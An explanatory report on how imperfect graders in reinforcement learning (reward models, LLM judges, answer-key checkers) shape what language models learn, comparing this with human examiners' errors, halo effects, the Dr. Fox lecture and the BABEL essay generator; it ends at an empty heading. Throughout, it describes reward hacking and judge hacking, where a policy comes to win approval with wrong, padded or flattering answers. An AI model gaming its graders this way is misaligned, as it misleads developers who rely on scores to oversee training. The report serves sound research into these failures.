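# How fallible graders shape what a trained model learns to say

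## What a grader does when a language model is trained

A large language model first learns to predict text. Its developers then train it further on answers it writes itself, using a form of reinforcement learning. The model answers a question, a grader scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The grader can be a person, a program with an answer key, a statistical model of human preferences or another language model, and all of them make mistakes. The algorithm receives only the score, so an answer approved by mistake is reinforced as much as one that deserved approval. Over many repetitions, the grader's mistakes can turn into habits of the model, such as fluent wrong answers, padding, flattery and needless refusals.

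Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained a small language model (1.5 billion parameters) on school arithmetic and used a larger one (7 billion) as the grader. One problem asks how many pictures three children have altogether if Randy draws 5, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. At training step 57, the small model correctly worked out 8 pictures for Peter and 28 for Quincy and set up the sum 5 + 8 + 28, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Wang gave the larger model the problem and the solution, without an answer key, and asked it whether the final answer was correct, Yes or No. Wang then converted the model's relative preference for Yes into a score between 0 and 1. The incorrect solution scored 0.82, high enough to count as accepted.

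The solution looks correct except for the last sum. Plausibility grading means scoring an answer by how right it looks instead of whether it is right, and Wang thinks graders without an answer key generally grade this way.

### The training loop

Researchers call the model under training the policy and treat it as a probability distribution over possible answers. The policy can answer the same question differently each time, and training moves probability from some of these answers to others. It has already been trained in other ways before reinforcement learning starts. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a common sequence in which the model first imitates worked examples, then learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and then enters reinforcement learning.

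*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a widely used version of the loop called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO works as follows.

1. The policy writes a group of answers to one question. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question, Wang 8.
2. The grader scores every answer in the group.
3. The algorithm works out how far each score lies above or below the group's average. This is the answer's advantage:

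   advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

4. The algorithm changes the policy's parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and answers with a negative one less probable. The larger the advantage, the stronger the push.

Suppose a policy writes eight answers to the pictures problem, and the grader gives 1 to each answer it accepts and 0 to each it rejects. (Wang used the graded score itself as the reward; ones and zeros simplify the arithmetic.) The grader accepts three answers, two that reach 41 and the one that reaches 31. The mean score is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is 0.484. Each accepted answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.375) / 0.484, about +1.29, and each rejected answer has (0 − 0.375) / 0.484, about −0.77. The wrong answer, 31, gets the same advantage as the two correct answers.

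If the grader had rejected the wrong answer, the mean would have been 0.25, and the advantages would have been +1.73 for each of the two correct answers and −0.58 for the wrong one. The mistake therefore reverses the push on the wrong answer. It also weakens the push on the correct ones by about a quarter, because they no longer stand out as much from their group.

When the grader scores only the finished answer, GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in it, so the correct steps about Peter and Quincy and the faulty sum at the end become more likely together. *DeepSeekMath* also tried scoring each reasoning step separately, which relies just as much on the grader that scores the steps.

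Only differences within the group count, so if a grader accepts all eight answers or none, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) cite an analysis in which GRPO raises the policy's success rate above the starting model's. The analysis holds for any reward with two values, so "success" means acceptance by the grader. Gupta and Joshi conclude that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including wrong answers.

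Developers vary this calculation. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, describes training on long agent tasks without dividing by the standard deviation, which would make the advantages in the example +0.625 and −0.375. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), on another Chinese open-weight model, describes replacing the group mean with a second network's prediction of the score an answer will get. Neither change lets the algorithm detect that 31 is wrong.

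### Which graders developers use in 2026

For reasoning tasks, *Step 3.5 Flash* draws 16 answers to each of 256 questions before every round of updates, which makes 4,096 answers to score. No team of people could read them fast enough to keep up with the training run, and human raters do most of their work outside the training loop. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 lists the tasks of the company's crowd workers as preference selection (choosing the best of two or more answers), safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

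A reward model extends such choices to answers that no person has read. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) sets out the usual construction, which rests on the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. The reward model R gives every answer a number, and the difference between two numbers fixes the probability that a rater prefers one answer to the other:

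P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

With equal numbers, the probability is 50%. A lead of one point makes it 73%, and a lead of two points makes it 88%. Developers fit R so that these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible, then use R as the grader in the training loop. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). R estimates which answer people would pick, whether or not they would pick it for being correct.

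In 2026, developers differ on whether to use reward models that output a single number. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek has dropped them. *GLM-5* keeps them as part of a mixture because they are efficient and give a steady signal, but acknowledges that a policy can exploit them more easily through superficial patterns. The mixture also includes generative reward models, which are language models that write out an evaluation. *GLM-5* rates these as harder to exploit but more variable in their scores. For tasks without a checkable answer, *Step 3.5 Flash* uses a hybrid, a language model trained on preference pairs that reasons about an answer and states how confident it is that the answer beats a fixed comparison answer. The developers deduct points for excessive length and set the reward to zero for fabricated citations, overconfident claims and inconsistent use of language.

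A language model used as a grader is called a judge. (Many papers say "verifier", a word that also covers answer keys and tests.) Some judges receive a correct answer to compare with. A reference-free judge, like the one that accepted 31 pictures, sees only the question and the answer. Open-ended work, such as writing or research reports, may have no single correct answer, so developers often give the judge a rubric, a written list of criteria that it checks one by one. *DeepSeek-V4* uses judges with rubrics for tasks that are hard to check. The policy itself is the judge in these tasks, so the same network writes answers and grades them, and training improves both abilities together. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that rubrics extend reinforcement learning beyond mathematics and code but make the result depend heavily on the quality of the judge.

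When a question has a definite answer, the grader can be a simple program that extracts the final result and compares it with an answer key, or runs the policy's code against a set of tests. Training on such scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *DeepSeek-V4* uses rules and test cases for everything that is easy to check, and *Step 3.5 Flash* uses rule-based programs for logic, code and instruction-following. These programs also make mistakes. Gupta and Joshi give the example of a checker that compares strings of characters and so fails to recognise "1/2" and "0.5" as the same number. *Step 3.5 Flash* reports that, in a comparison over 450 training steps, model-based graders for science and mathematics questions did better than a standard rule-based checker by 2.0% on average.

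Most large models thus learn from several graders, sometimes indirectly. DeepSeek trains separate specialist models by reinforcement learning, each with rewards suited to its field, and then trains the final model to imitate them. A grader that scored only a specialist can therefore still influence the final model.

### Proxy reward, true reward and the ways they part

The proxy reward is the score the grader gives, and training maximises it. The true reward is the score the answer deserves by the standard the designers had in mind. For the 31 pictures, the proxy reward was 0.82 and the true reward was 0.

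Designers choose the standard by which answers are judged. Gupta and Joshi point out that if designers care about valid reasoning, a correct result reached through faulty steps deserves no reward, although an answer key would pass it. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* adds that even with a reliable check of correctness, designers must still decide how much style, consistency or length should count. *GLM-5* describes training for empathy and natural expression as well as factual accuracy, and the true reward for qualities like these is much harder to define, let alone measure.

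A false acceptance is a wrong or bad answer that the grader accepts, and a false rejection is a right or good answer that it rejects. The false acceptance rate is a share of only the wrong answers, and the false rejection rate is a share of only the right ones, so both are easy to misread. Wang set the acceptance threshold so that, before training, the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted 80% of the small model's right answers, and at that threshold it also accepted about 22% of the wrong ones. If half of 1,000 answers are right, a judge with these rates accepts 400 right answers and 109 wrong ones, so roughly one accepted answer in five is wrong. On harder questions, where only a tenth of the answers are right, the same rates give 80 right answers and 196 wrong ones, so about seven in ten of the answers that training reinforces are wrong.

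*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. A random error doesn't depend on any feature of the question or answer except whether the answer is right. For example, if a grader reversed one verdict in five at random, its error rates would stay the same however the policy changed. A systematic error depends on some other feature. The paper's experiments used graders that accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", or rejected correct answers written in a particular notation. The rate of such errors can change during training, because the policy can come to produce the feature that wins approval or avoid the one that leads to rejection. An error rate measured before training therefore describes the grader only on the answers the policy was giving at the time.

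The 31 pictures alone are not enough to tell which kind of error the judge made. If the judge tends to pass any tidy solution with plausible intermediate steps, the error is systematic, and the policy can get the same approval on other problems. If nothing about the answer caused the approval, the policy has nothing in it to repeat.

Reward hacking occurs when proxy reward rises but true reward does not. It requires no cunning from the model, only a training algorithm that makes accepted answers more likely. In Wang's runs, the judges accepted a growing share of answers to problems kept out of training, while accuracy on those problems barely rose or fell. Wang could see this only because the problems came with answer keys, which the judges never received. Egashira and colleagues likewise kept to arithmetic, where answers are easy to check exactly, so that they could track both rewards. Developers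 who use a reference-free judge because they have no answer key can't measure accuracy this way, so a run that hacks the judge can look successful on their charts.

The KL penalty is a common restraint. It charges the policy for moving away from the model it started from, so that training maximises

average proxy reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two models' probabilities for answers differ, and β sets the price of the difference. *DeepSeekMath* used a β of 0.04, *Step 3.5 Flash* used 0.001 in its final stage, and Wang used no penalty at all. The penalty limits how far the policy can travel towards the grader's mistakes, but it charges the same for a move towards correct answers. It may also have a moving anchor. When *DeepSeekMath* ran the procedure in several rounds, each round took the current policy as its new starting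 point, so whatever habits the policy had picked up by then no longer cost it anything.

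## How human examiners err, and how candidates adapt

Education researchers and psychologists have been measuring human graders' mistakes for more than a century. Their results matter for language models partly because reward models learn from human choices, so whatever sways a human rater can also affect the reward model's scores. Examinations also offer a long record of what happens when candidates learn what their graders like.

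### Different marks for the same work

In 1912 the American researchers Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott sent copies of the same two English papers to 200 high schools and analysed 142 replies. *Reliability of Grading High School Work in English* (Brimi, 2011) recounts the results. Marks for a single paper differed by as much as 35 or 40 points out of 100. Twenty-two teachers failed a paper that the pupil's own teacher had passed, even though that teacher was stricter than the median respondent. Some schools had a pass mark of 70 and others 75, but this made little difference to the median marks.

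Starch and Elliott then repeated the exercise with mathematics, expecting more agreement, but found even less. According to Meadows and Billington's review of research on marking reliability, Starch and Elliott's explanation was that some teachers took the script's untidy appearance into account and others ignored it. The teachers disagreed about which qualities to mark as well as how good the pupil's work was.

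Brimi tested whether training would help. Ninety teachers from one school district spent 16 hours in the summer, and a few more during the school year, learning to mark writing by seven traits, including ideas, organisation and word choice. Brimi then asked each teacher to devise a 100-point rubric from the traits and mark the same essay with it. The 73 who used a 100-point scale gave the essay anything from 50 to 96. Brimi had given it 83. The essay argued that abortion should be illegal, and Brimi concedes that the teachers' own views may have widened the spread. Brimi also let each teacher decide how to weight the traits, so their rubrics could differ.

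Diederich, French and Carlton (1961), in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, had many judges grade the same student papers. More than half the variability in the grades came from random error or from the preferences of individual readers. Torgerson and Green (1950), in *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, analysed the marks that 20 readers gave to 38 essays and found considerable agreement. They also found weak signs of three schools of thought about good writing, though these may have been due to chance. The two results are compatible, since readers can broadly agree on which essays are better and still give the same essay very different marks.

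Random error and personal preference look alike in a table of marks, but researchers can separate them by asking an examiner to mark the same work twice. A preference, such as a dislike of long sentences, should affect both marks the same way. Evening Star's *Element of Change* (1935), a New Zealand newspaper report, describes such a test. Examiners re-marked papers they had first marked 12 to 19 months earlier, and changed their verdict of fail, pass or credit in 92 of 210 cases (44%), which a fixed personal standard can't explain.

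### Halo effects

The halo effect is the tendency of one good impression to raise a grader's scores on unrelated qualities. The psychologist Edward Thorndike studied it in 1920 using ratings of military personnel. According to *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early handbook on selecting staff, one judge rated 137 aviation cadets, and the judge's scores for intelligence had a correlation of 0.58 with scores for leadership, 0.64 with character and 0.51 with physique. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation between two sets of scores, and 1 means they rise and fall in perfect step.) When eight judges rated the same men, their scores for general ability as an officer and for flying, a specialised skill, had an average correlation of 0.67.

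Correlations like these don't prove that one judgement influenced another, because intelligent cadets may really have been better leaders. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, therefore ran an experiment that varied the general impression but kept the qualities to be rated the same. They filmed two interviews of about seven minutes with the same lecturer, a French-speaking Belgian with a fairly strong accent in English. In the warm version, he welcomed class discussion and described assignments that students enjoyed. In the cold version, he allowed little discussion and set weekly quizzes because he didn't trust students to do the reading.

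Nisbett and Wilson divided 118 students at the University of Michigan between the two versions. On an eight-point scale of liking, the lecturer averaged 5.48 in the warm version and 3.18 in the cold one. About half the students who saw the warm version found his accent appealing, while an overwhelming majority of those who saw the cold version found it irritating. Ratings of his looks and mannerisms shifted in the same direction. To check that he hadn't simply smiled more in the warm interview, they showed both films without sound to another 34 students, who rated his looks and mannerisms nearly the same in each.

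A silent film can't rule out a change in his accent. Another experiment, *When You're Hot, You're Hot!*, avoids this difficulty because it varied only how a lecturer was described. It reports that students who had heard he was warm rated him a more effective teacher than students who had heard he was cold.

Nisbett and Wilson distinguish a weak halo effect from a strong one. In the weak form, a rater who knows little about a quality guesses it from a general impression. In the strong form, the general impression alters judgements that the rater had enough information to make independently. The students in their experiment could see the lecturer's face and hear his accent, so the experiment supports the strong form. Giving graders more information about what they are grading will therefore not necessarily remove the error.

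The students also misunderstood their own judgements. Most of those asked said that liking or disliking the lecturer had not affected their ratings of his looks, mannerisms and accent. Those who had seen the cold version tended to report the reverse, that these traits had made them like him less. A grader can therefore be sincere but wrong about why they gave a score.

Halo effects also bias the grading of written work. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by David Landy and Harold Sigall (1974) in which male college students rated an essay substantially higher when they believed the writer was an attractive woman rather than an unattractive one. The difference was especially large when the essay was poor.

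Malouff and Thorsteinsson (2016), in *Bias in grading*, combined 23 analyses from 20 experiments with a total of 1,935 graders. The experimenters gave graders irrelevant information about a student, such as the student's ethnic background, looks, educational difficulties or earlier performance. This shifted marks by an average of 0.36 standard deviations. If marks follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would move a piece of work from the 50th percentile to about the 64th. The effect did not differ significantly between types of information, or between primary school and university work. The average combines halo effects with prejudices about groups, so it measures the influence of irrelevant information in general.

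Schools can remove some of this influence by hiding the student's name. A judge in model training usually has no student to form an impression of, but it still reads the whole answer, and a confident tone or neat layout could affect how it rates the reasoning. The design of the scoring form may also matter. Saal, Downey and Lahey's 1980 review of research on rating errors, *Rating the Ratings*, mentions a 1949 finding that the correlation between ratings of two traits seemed to depend on how close together the traits were on the form.

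### Severity, leniency and central tendency

Saal and colleagues also clarify several errors that researchers had defined inconsistently. Severity is the tendency to score work lower than it deserves, and leniency is the tendency to score it higher. Central tendency is a reluctance to use either end of the scale, which makes scores bunch around the midpoint. Scores can also bunch around a high or low point, and Saal and colleagues recommend the broader term "range restriction" for bunching anywhere on the scale.

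Severity and leniency are hard to measure because researchers seldom know what score the work deserves. Many compare the average rating with the midpoint of the scale instead. Saal and colleagues object that this assumes average performance falls at the midpoint, even though employers select and train people to perform above it.

*How effective is fast and automated feedback to examiners* (2009) describes how an examination board corrects for a severe or lenient examiner by adding marks to the examiner's scripts, or subtracting them, to bring the marking into line with a senior colleague's. This works only if the examiner is consistently severe or lenient, and some examiners' standards change as marking goes on.

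The GRPO algorithm makes a similar correction automatically, because it measures each score against its group's average. Suppose four answers deserve 2, 4, 6 and 8 points out of 10. The table gives the advantage of each answer under an accurate grader and three inaccurate ones.

| Grader | Scores given | Resulting advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 2, 4, 6, 8 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |
| Severe: takes 2 points off every answer | 0, 2, 4, 6 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |
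| Central tendency: halves every answer's distance from 5 | 3.5, 4.5, 5.5, 6.5 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |
| Halo effect: adds 3 points to the second answer for its confident tone | 2, 7, 6, 8 | −1.65, +0.55, +0.11, +0.99 |

The severe grader and the cautious one leave training unchanged. The halo effect makes training encourage the second answer instead of discouraging it, and encourage both of the better answers less strongly. These results depend on the grader using a range of scores. If it can only accept or reject, a severe grader rejects answers that an accurate one would accept, and the advantages change. Bunched scores also do harm when the grader makes random errors, because even a small error can then put two answers in the wrong order.

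### High ratings for an empty lecture

In the best-known experiment on plausibility grading, published in 1973, Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly had an actor lecture as "Dr. Myron L. Fox", an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour. His script, on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education", was made up of contradictions, invented words and conclusions that did not follow, and the researchers coached him to be warm, lively and funny. Merritt's *Bias, the Brain, and Student Evaluations of Teaching* reports that three audiences, one live and two on video, gave him overwhelmingly positive evaluations. The audiences totalled 55 people, including psychiatrists, psychologists and educators, and some of their comments praised his analysis of the subject. According to Armstrong's *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige* (1980), nobody realised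 that the lecture was nonsense.

Naftulin and colleagues concluded that students' satisfaction may reflect little more than an illusion of having learned, but their design could not establish this. Above all, their questionnaire did not ask people whether they had learned anything. It also offered only "yes" and "no" as answers, and people tend to agree with statements whatever the content. The study had no control group, the introduction presented Fox as a world expert, and the audiences were unlikely to know game theory.

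Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox Research (1973) Rerevisited*, showed the original film to several samples of students and addressed these objections in turn. As Kurtz (2014) describes in *Reevaluating ‘Dr. Fox Effect,’ Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lesson*, they replaced the yes/no answers with six-point scales, reversed the wording of questions, cut the flattering introduction and warned some students about the tendency to agree. They also showed the film to graduate students who had studied game theory. The ratings stayed high every time, but when asked whether they had learned anything from the lecture, almost all the students said no.

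The students enjoyed the Fox lecture but did not think it had taught them anything. Their ratings depended heavily on what they were asked, and a questionnaire about the speaker's delivery gave them no chance to report that the content was empty. This is encouraging for anyone who writes instructions for graders, but the lecture was an extreme case. It is harder to find one wrong step in an otherwise sound argument than to notice that an hour of talk has taught nothing.

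The original interpretation lasted for decades partly because few people checked it. Kurtz reports that when a researcher wrote to 70 authors who had cited the 1973 article, only five of the 48 who replied had watched the film. Babad had also cited the article before seeing the film, and he changed his mind about the research after watching it.

Other researchers varied content and delivery separately, which the 1973 experiment had not done. In a study by Ware and Reed Williams, whose abstract appears in Discover's *Boys and girls, please open your textbooks to page 69*, 207 students rated a lecture and then took a 26-item test on it. When the delivery was dull, students gave higher ratings to lectures that covered more, but when it was lively, they rated thin lectures about as highly as full ones. Knight (1977) recounts in *The Dr. Fox Effect* that Williams and Ware found the same pattern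 in 1976 with three levels of content, two styles of delivery and two levels of incentive. Merritt cites a meta-analysis of such experiments in which an entertaining style raised ratings by about 1.2 points on a five-point scale, while the effect of more content was inconsistent and generally much smaller.

In the study with 207 students, lively delivery also raised test scores, so the students were partly right to value it. But they gave it so much weight that differences in content disappeared from their ratings. A grader can pick up a habit like this because it usually works, but it fails when someone delivers poor content in a lively style.

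Armstrong looked for a similar effect in writing. He rewrote the conclusions of four management papers to be easier or harder to read, keeping the content the same. Thirty-two professors, most of whom had refereed for journals, rated the competence of the research on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated the easy versions significantly lower. For one paper, the original averaged 4.6 and the easy version 2.9.

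Armstrong calls his evidence that obscurity impresses readers modest, and his figures suggest a narrower conclusion. He wrote harder versions of only two of the passages, and both scored slightly below the originals (3.6 against 3.9, and 4.1 against 4.3). His easy versions were much simpler than anything in the easiest management journals, so the professors may have marked down prose that didn't sound like an academic paper, without being more impressed the harder it got. That would still be plausibility grading, since the research was the same in every version.

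### Writing for the grader

Once candidates or their teachers know what earns marks, they can supply it directly. George Hillocks, whose work Brimi summarises, studied American states' writing tests and found that they rewarded a set formula, usually the five-paragraph essay, and did not encourage sound argument. He also argued that many teachers had learned most of what they knew about writing from the tests. These teachers then taught the formula as good writing, so pupils could learn to use it without thinking about an examiner.

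Elizabeth Kahn studied a group of 15 high school teachers who, as Brimi relates, wrote a common rubric and exchanged papers so that nobody marked their own students. These were sensible precautions against inconsistency and favouritism, but Kahn judged that the rubric measured whether students could produce a fairly rigid five-paragraph composition more than whether their ideas were persuasive. Marking consistently by such a rubric rewards students more dependably for following the form.

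Brimi also cites Lisa Scherff and Carolyn Piazza's survey of Florida high school students, who reported writing more than in the past but spending little class time discussing and revising drafts. The state test called for a finished piece of writing, and teaching had moved towards producing one.

Education researchers use the term "score inflation" for a rise in test scores that exceeds the rise in what students know or can do. It is the exam counterpart of reward hacking. Changes in teaching like those in Florida may cause score inflation, but they are not evidence of its size. To measure it, researchers need a second test of the same abilities, one that teachers have not prepared their students for.

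Computer programs have scored essays since 1966. Les Perelman, a former director of undergraduate writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is among their leading critics. In *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, he notes that advocates first justified the programs by how closely their scores matched those of human graders, and that this turned out not to be enough. If hurried examiners tend to give longer essays higher marks, for example, a program can match their marks quite well by counting words. Its high agreement with the examiners would then partly reflect their mistake, and a candidate could get higher marks from both by writing more, a risk that also applies to reward models.

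Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation, invited experts to write essays that would mislead its scoring program, e-rater. *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001) uses the results to describe how such a program may misjudge essays if it is the only grader in an important exam. A follow-up, *Stumping e-rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2014), reports that ETS responded by adding flags for such essays to later versions of e-rater.

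Perelman automated the attack by building BABEL, the Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator, with students from MIT and Harvard. It turns a few keywords into a complete essay. *Computer Writer Vs. Computer Grader* (2014), a post on the teacher's blog Curmudgucation, gives an example generated from the single keyword "privacy". The essay's first word was "Privateness", and its sentences were grammatical, well organised and bloated.

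The generator works because scoring programs rely on measurable features that stand in for qualities of writing, which Perelman calls numerical proxies in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*. A program can't directly measure a mature vocabulary, for instance, but it can count rare words. BABEL's essays have these features but no coherent meaning, and Perelman reports that they could get high scores from several scoring programs.

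ETS researchers responded with a filter that Perelman acknowledges can identify BABEL's output. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) describe how developers build in flags for essays that look abnormal, but they admit that developers "almost certainly will not think of everything" and depend partly on the writing community to find weaknesses. Perelman objects that the filter is unnecessary because no candidate could use BABEL during an examination. He built it to show that students could insert the right features into any essay, however incoherent. A filter that detects BABEL's output does not stop a student who has memorised some rare words and a few all-purpose sentences.

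### Candidates and policies compared

The comparison with model training holds where scores determine which behaviours are kept. A school that drops exercises that earn no marks and repeats those that do will drift towards the examiner's preferences, even if every teacher means well. GRPO moves a policy towards its grader's preferences in the same way, by making high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

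Besides learning from their scores, candidates can read the marking criteria, study past papers and ask a teacher what examiners want, so they can target a weakness in the marking from the first attempt. A training algorithm works without this understanding. The policy only has to produce the rewarded feature occasionally by chance for training to make it more frequent. Candidates also have reasons to write well besides marks, such as wanting to understand the subject or use it later.

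Human candidates and models differ even more in how many attempts they get. A candidate may sit an examination once or twice and often receives a single mark for the whole performance. A candidate would be very unlikely to notice a quirk that appears in one answer in a thousand, but it would turn up about four times among the 4,096 answers in each training round of Step 3.5 Flash.

A large examination also spreads its candidates over many examiners. A student doesn't know which reader will get the essay, so matching the personal preferences that Diederich and colleagues found is mostly luck. But one judge often grades a policy for an entire run, so even a preference that no other grader shares can be worth learning. Perelman pointed out that a student can't bring a machine that generates endless variations of an essay into the examination hall, whereas a policy generates variations as a normal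 part of training. ETS could repair e-rater between examinations, after critics had found a weakness, but a policy can exploit a weakness for thousands of updates before anyone notices.

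## How well automated judges agree with people, and where they go wrong

Before replacing human graders with an automated judge, developers usually have it grade answers that people have also graded, then count how often the verdicts match. A poor judge can score well on this measure, so researchers also use others.

### Measures of agreement

Suppose a person and a judge grade the same 200 answers, and each accepts 180 of them (90%).

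| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 165 | 15 |
| Judge rejects | 15 | 5 |

They give the same verdict on 170 answers, so their percentage agreement is 85%. But two graders who each accepted 90% of answers at random would agree on 82% of them, because both would accept 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and both would reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.17

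A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges on AI agents' use of software tools, calls 0.4 to 0.6 "moderate" and 0.6 or higher "substantial". For scores on a scale, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalizes large differences between scores more than small ones.

Kappa measures agreement between graders, not their accuracy. When the six judges in *AgentJudgeBench* had the correct answer for comparison, pairs of them agreed on 79.1% of verdicts, with an average kappa of 0.42. Without it, agreement rose to 92.6% and kappa to 0.56. The paper attributes the rise to the judges using a narrower range of verdicts rather than to genuine consensus.

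If the person in the table is always right, the judge's false rejection rate is 15/180, or 8%, and its false acceptance rate is 15/20, or 75%. Percentage agreement hides the second figure because bad answers are rare. Macro-F1 gives rare verdicts the same weight as common ones. It starts from an F1 score for each verdict, which combines precision (how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict) with recall (how many of the answers that deserve the verdict get it):

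F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The judge's F1 is 0.92 for acceptances and 0.25 for rejections. Macro-F1 is the plain average, 0.58, which many papers write as 58.

Many judges give a graded score, and the developer chooses a threshold for acceptance. A higher threshold means fewer false acceptances but more false rejections, so the two error rates depend on the threshold as well as the judge. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so it does not depend on a threshold. If two right answers score 0.9 and 0.7 and two wrong ones score 0.82 and 0.3, the right answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, and the AUC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

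An AUC calculated over many questions can make a judge look more useful for training than it is. Scoring answers to easy questions above answers to hard ones raises the AUC, but GRPO only compares answers to the same question.

### Agreement with people

An early and influential result came from MT-Bench, a 2023 benchmark by Zheng and colleagues. Strong judges agreed with human preferences on general chat tasks more than 80% of the time, according to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026).

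Judges agree with people less often on a harder test. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) had people compare 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. For each of five criteria, such as truthfulness and naturalness, they chose the first answer, the second or a tie. Twelve automated judges then did the same. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched the human choice 68.8% of the time, while always giving the most common label would have scored 66.0%. It still did much better than the constant label on macro-F1, scoring 49.4 against 28.3. Its accuracy was low because people often saw no difference between the answers (on safety, 94.6% of their verdicts were ties), while judges picked a winner much more often. All twelve judges were older models by late 2026, so newer ones may do better.

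Only one annotator labelled each pair in *PRIMEAPE*, so it is unclear how often a second person would have agreed. Other studies measured agreement between experts as well as between experts and judges. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), kappa between the judges and the consensus of five experts was 0.77 to 0.84, depending on the quality scored, while kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.62 to 0.91. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a judge comparing research reports agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. That study covered just ten pairs of reports, and 58% is not far above chance, so the experts' agreement with each other is a low standard for the judge to meet.

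Agreement also depends on what the graders are scoring. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five judges and three people scored the same answers to questions about culture. The judges agreed with people 88% as much as people agreed with each other on task quality, but only 58% and 66% as much on two more subjective criteria. *SecRespond* (2026) reports high agreement, a weighted kappa of 0.94, between judges and a security expert who graded responses to computer break-ins with the same rubric. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) found that agreement was specific to the model, the prompt and the institution, so results from one setting may not carry over to another.

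Automated judges can agree with people on most items and still miss most of the faulty ones. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested judges on BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is meant to be acceptable English. Judges chose the same sentence as the human majority in 93.7% to 95.3% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did (93.4%). But about 5.5% of the pairs were faulty, and a panel of judges flagged only 1.7%, so it must have missed more than two-thirds of the faulty ones. The judges' F1 for finding faulty pairs was 0.16, compared with 0.37 for the five people. The judges nearly always chose the benchmark's intended answer, which was usually right.

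### Five candidate graders for one training run

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested several judges before choosing graders for their training experiments. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered 1,000 medical and 1,000 science questions, and each judge decided whether the answers met the criteria in a rubric. They compared each judge's verdicts with the majority verdict of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives percentages of all verdicts.

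| Judge | Agreement: medical | Agreement: science | False acceptances: medical | False acceptances: science | False rejections: medical | False rejections: science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 92.1 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4 | 90.8 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 75.8 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
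| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 67.5 | 37.1 | 31.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The 37.1% for Qwen3-30B-A3B is a share of all its medical verdicts, so its false acceptance rate must be higher. If the panel rejected 70% of the criteria, for example, the judge wrongly accepted 53% of those (37.1/70). The two weakest judges erred mostly by accepting criteria the panel had rejected. Gupta and Joshi find the same tendency in language-model graders generally, with exceptions.

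The panel can also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared its members' verdicts with those of medical and science experts, using about 3,200 verdicts in each field, and the members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 macro-F1. GPT-OSS-120B scored just over 80 in both fields, about the same as the panel members, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5. The panel members agreed with each other much more closely, each matching the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of verdicts. A judge's 92% agreement with the panel therefore measures how well it reproduces the panel's verdicts, including any mistakes. The comparison with experts used different rubrics and answers from older models, so it tests the panel's general competence rather than its accuracy on the answers in the table.

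### Order, length and formatting

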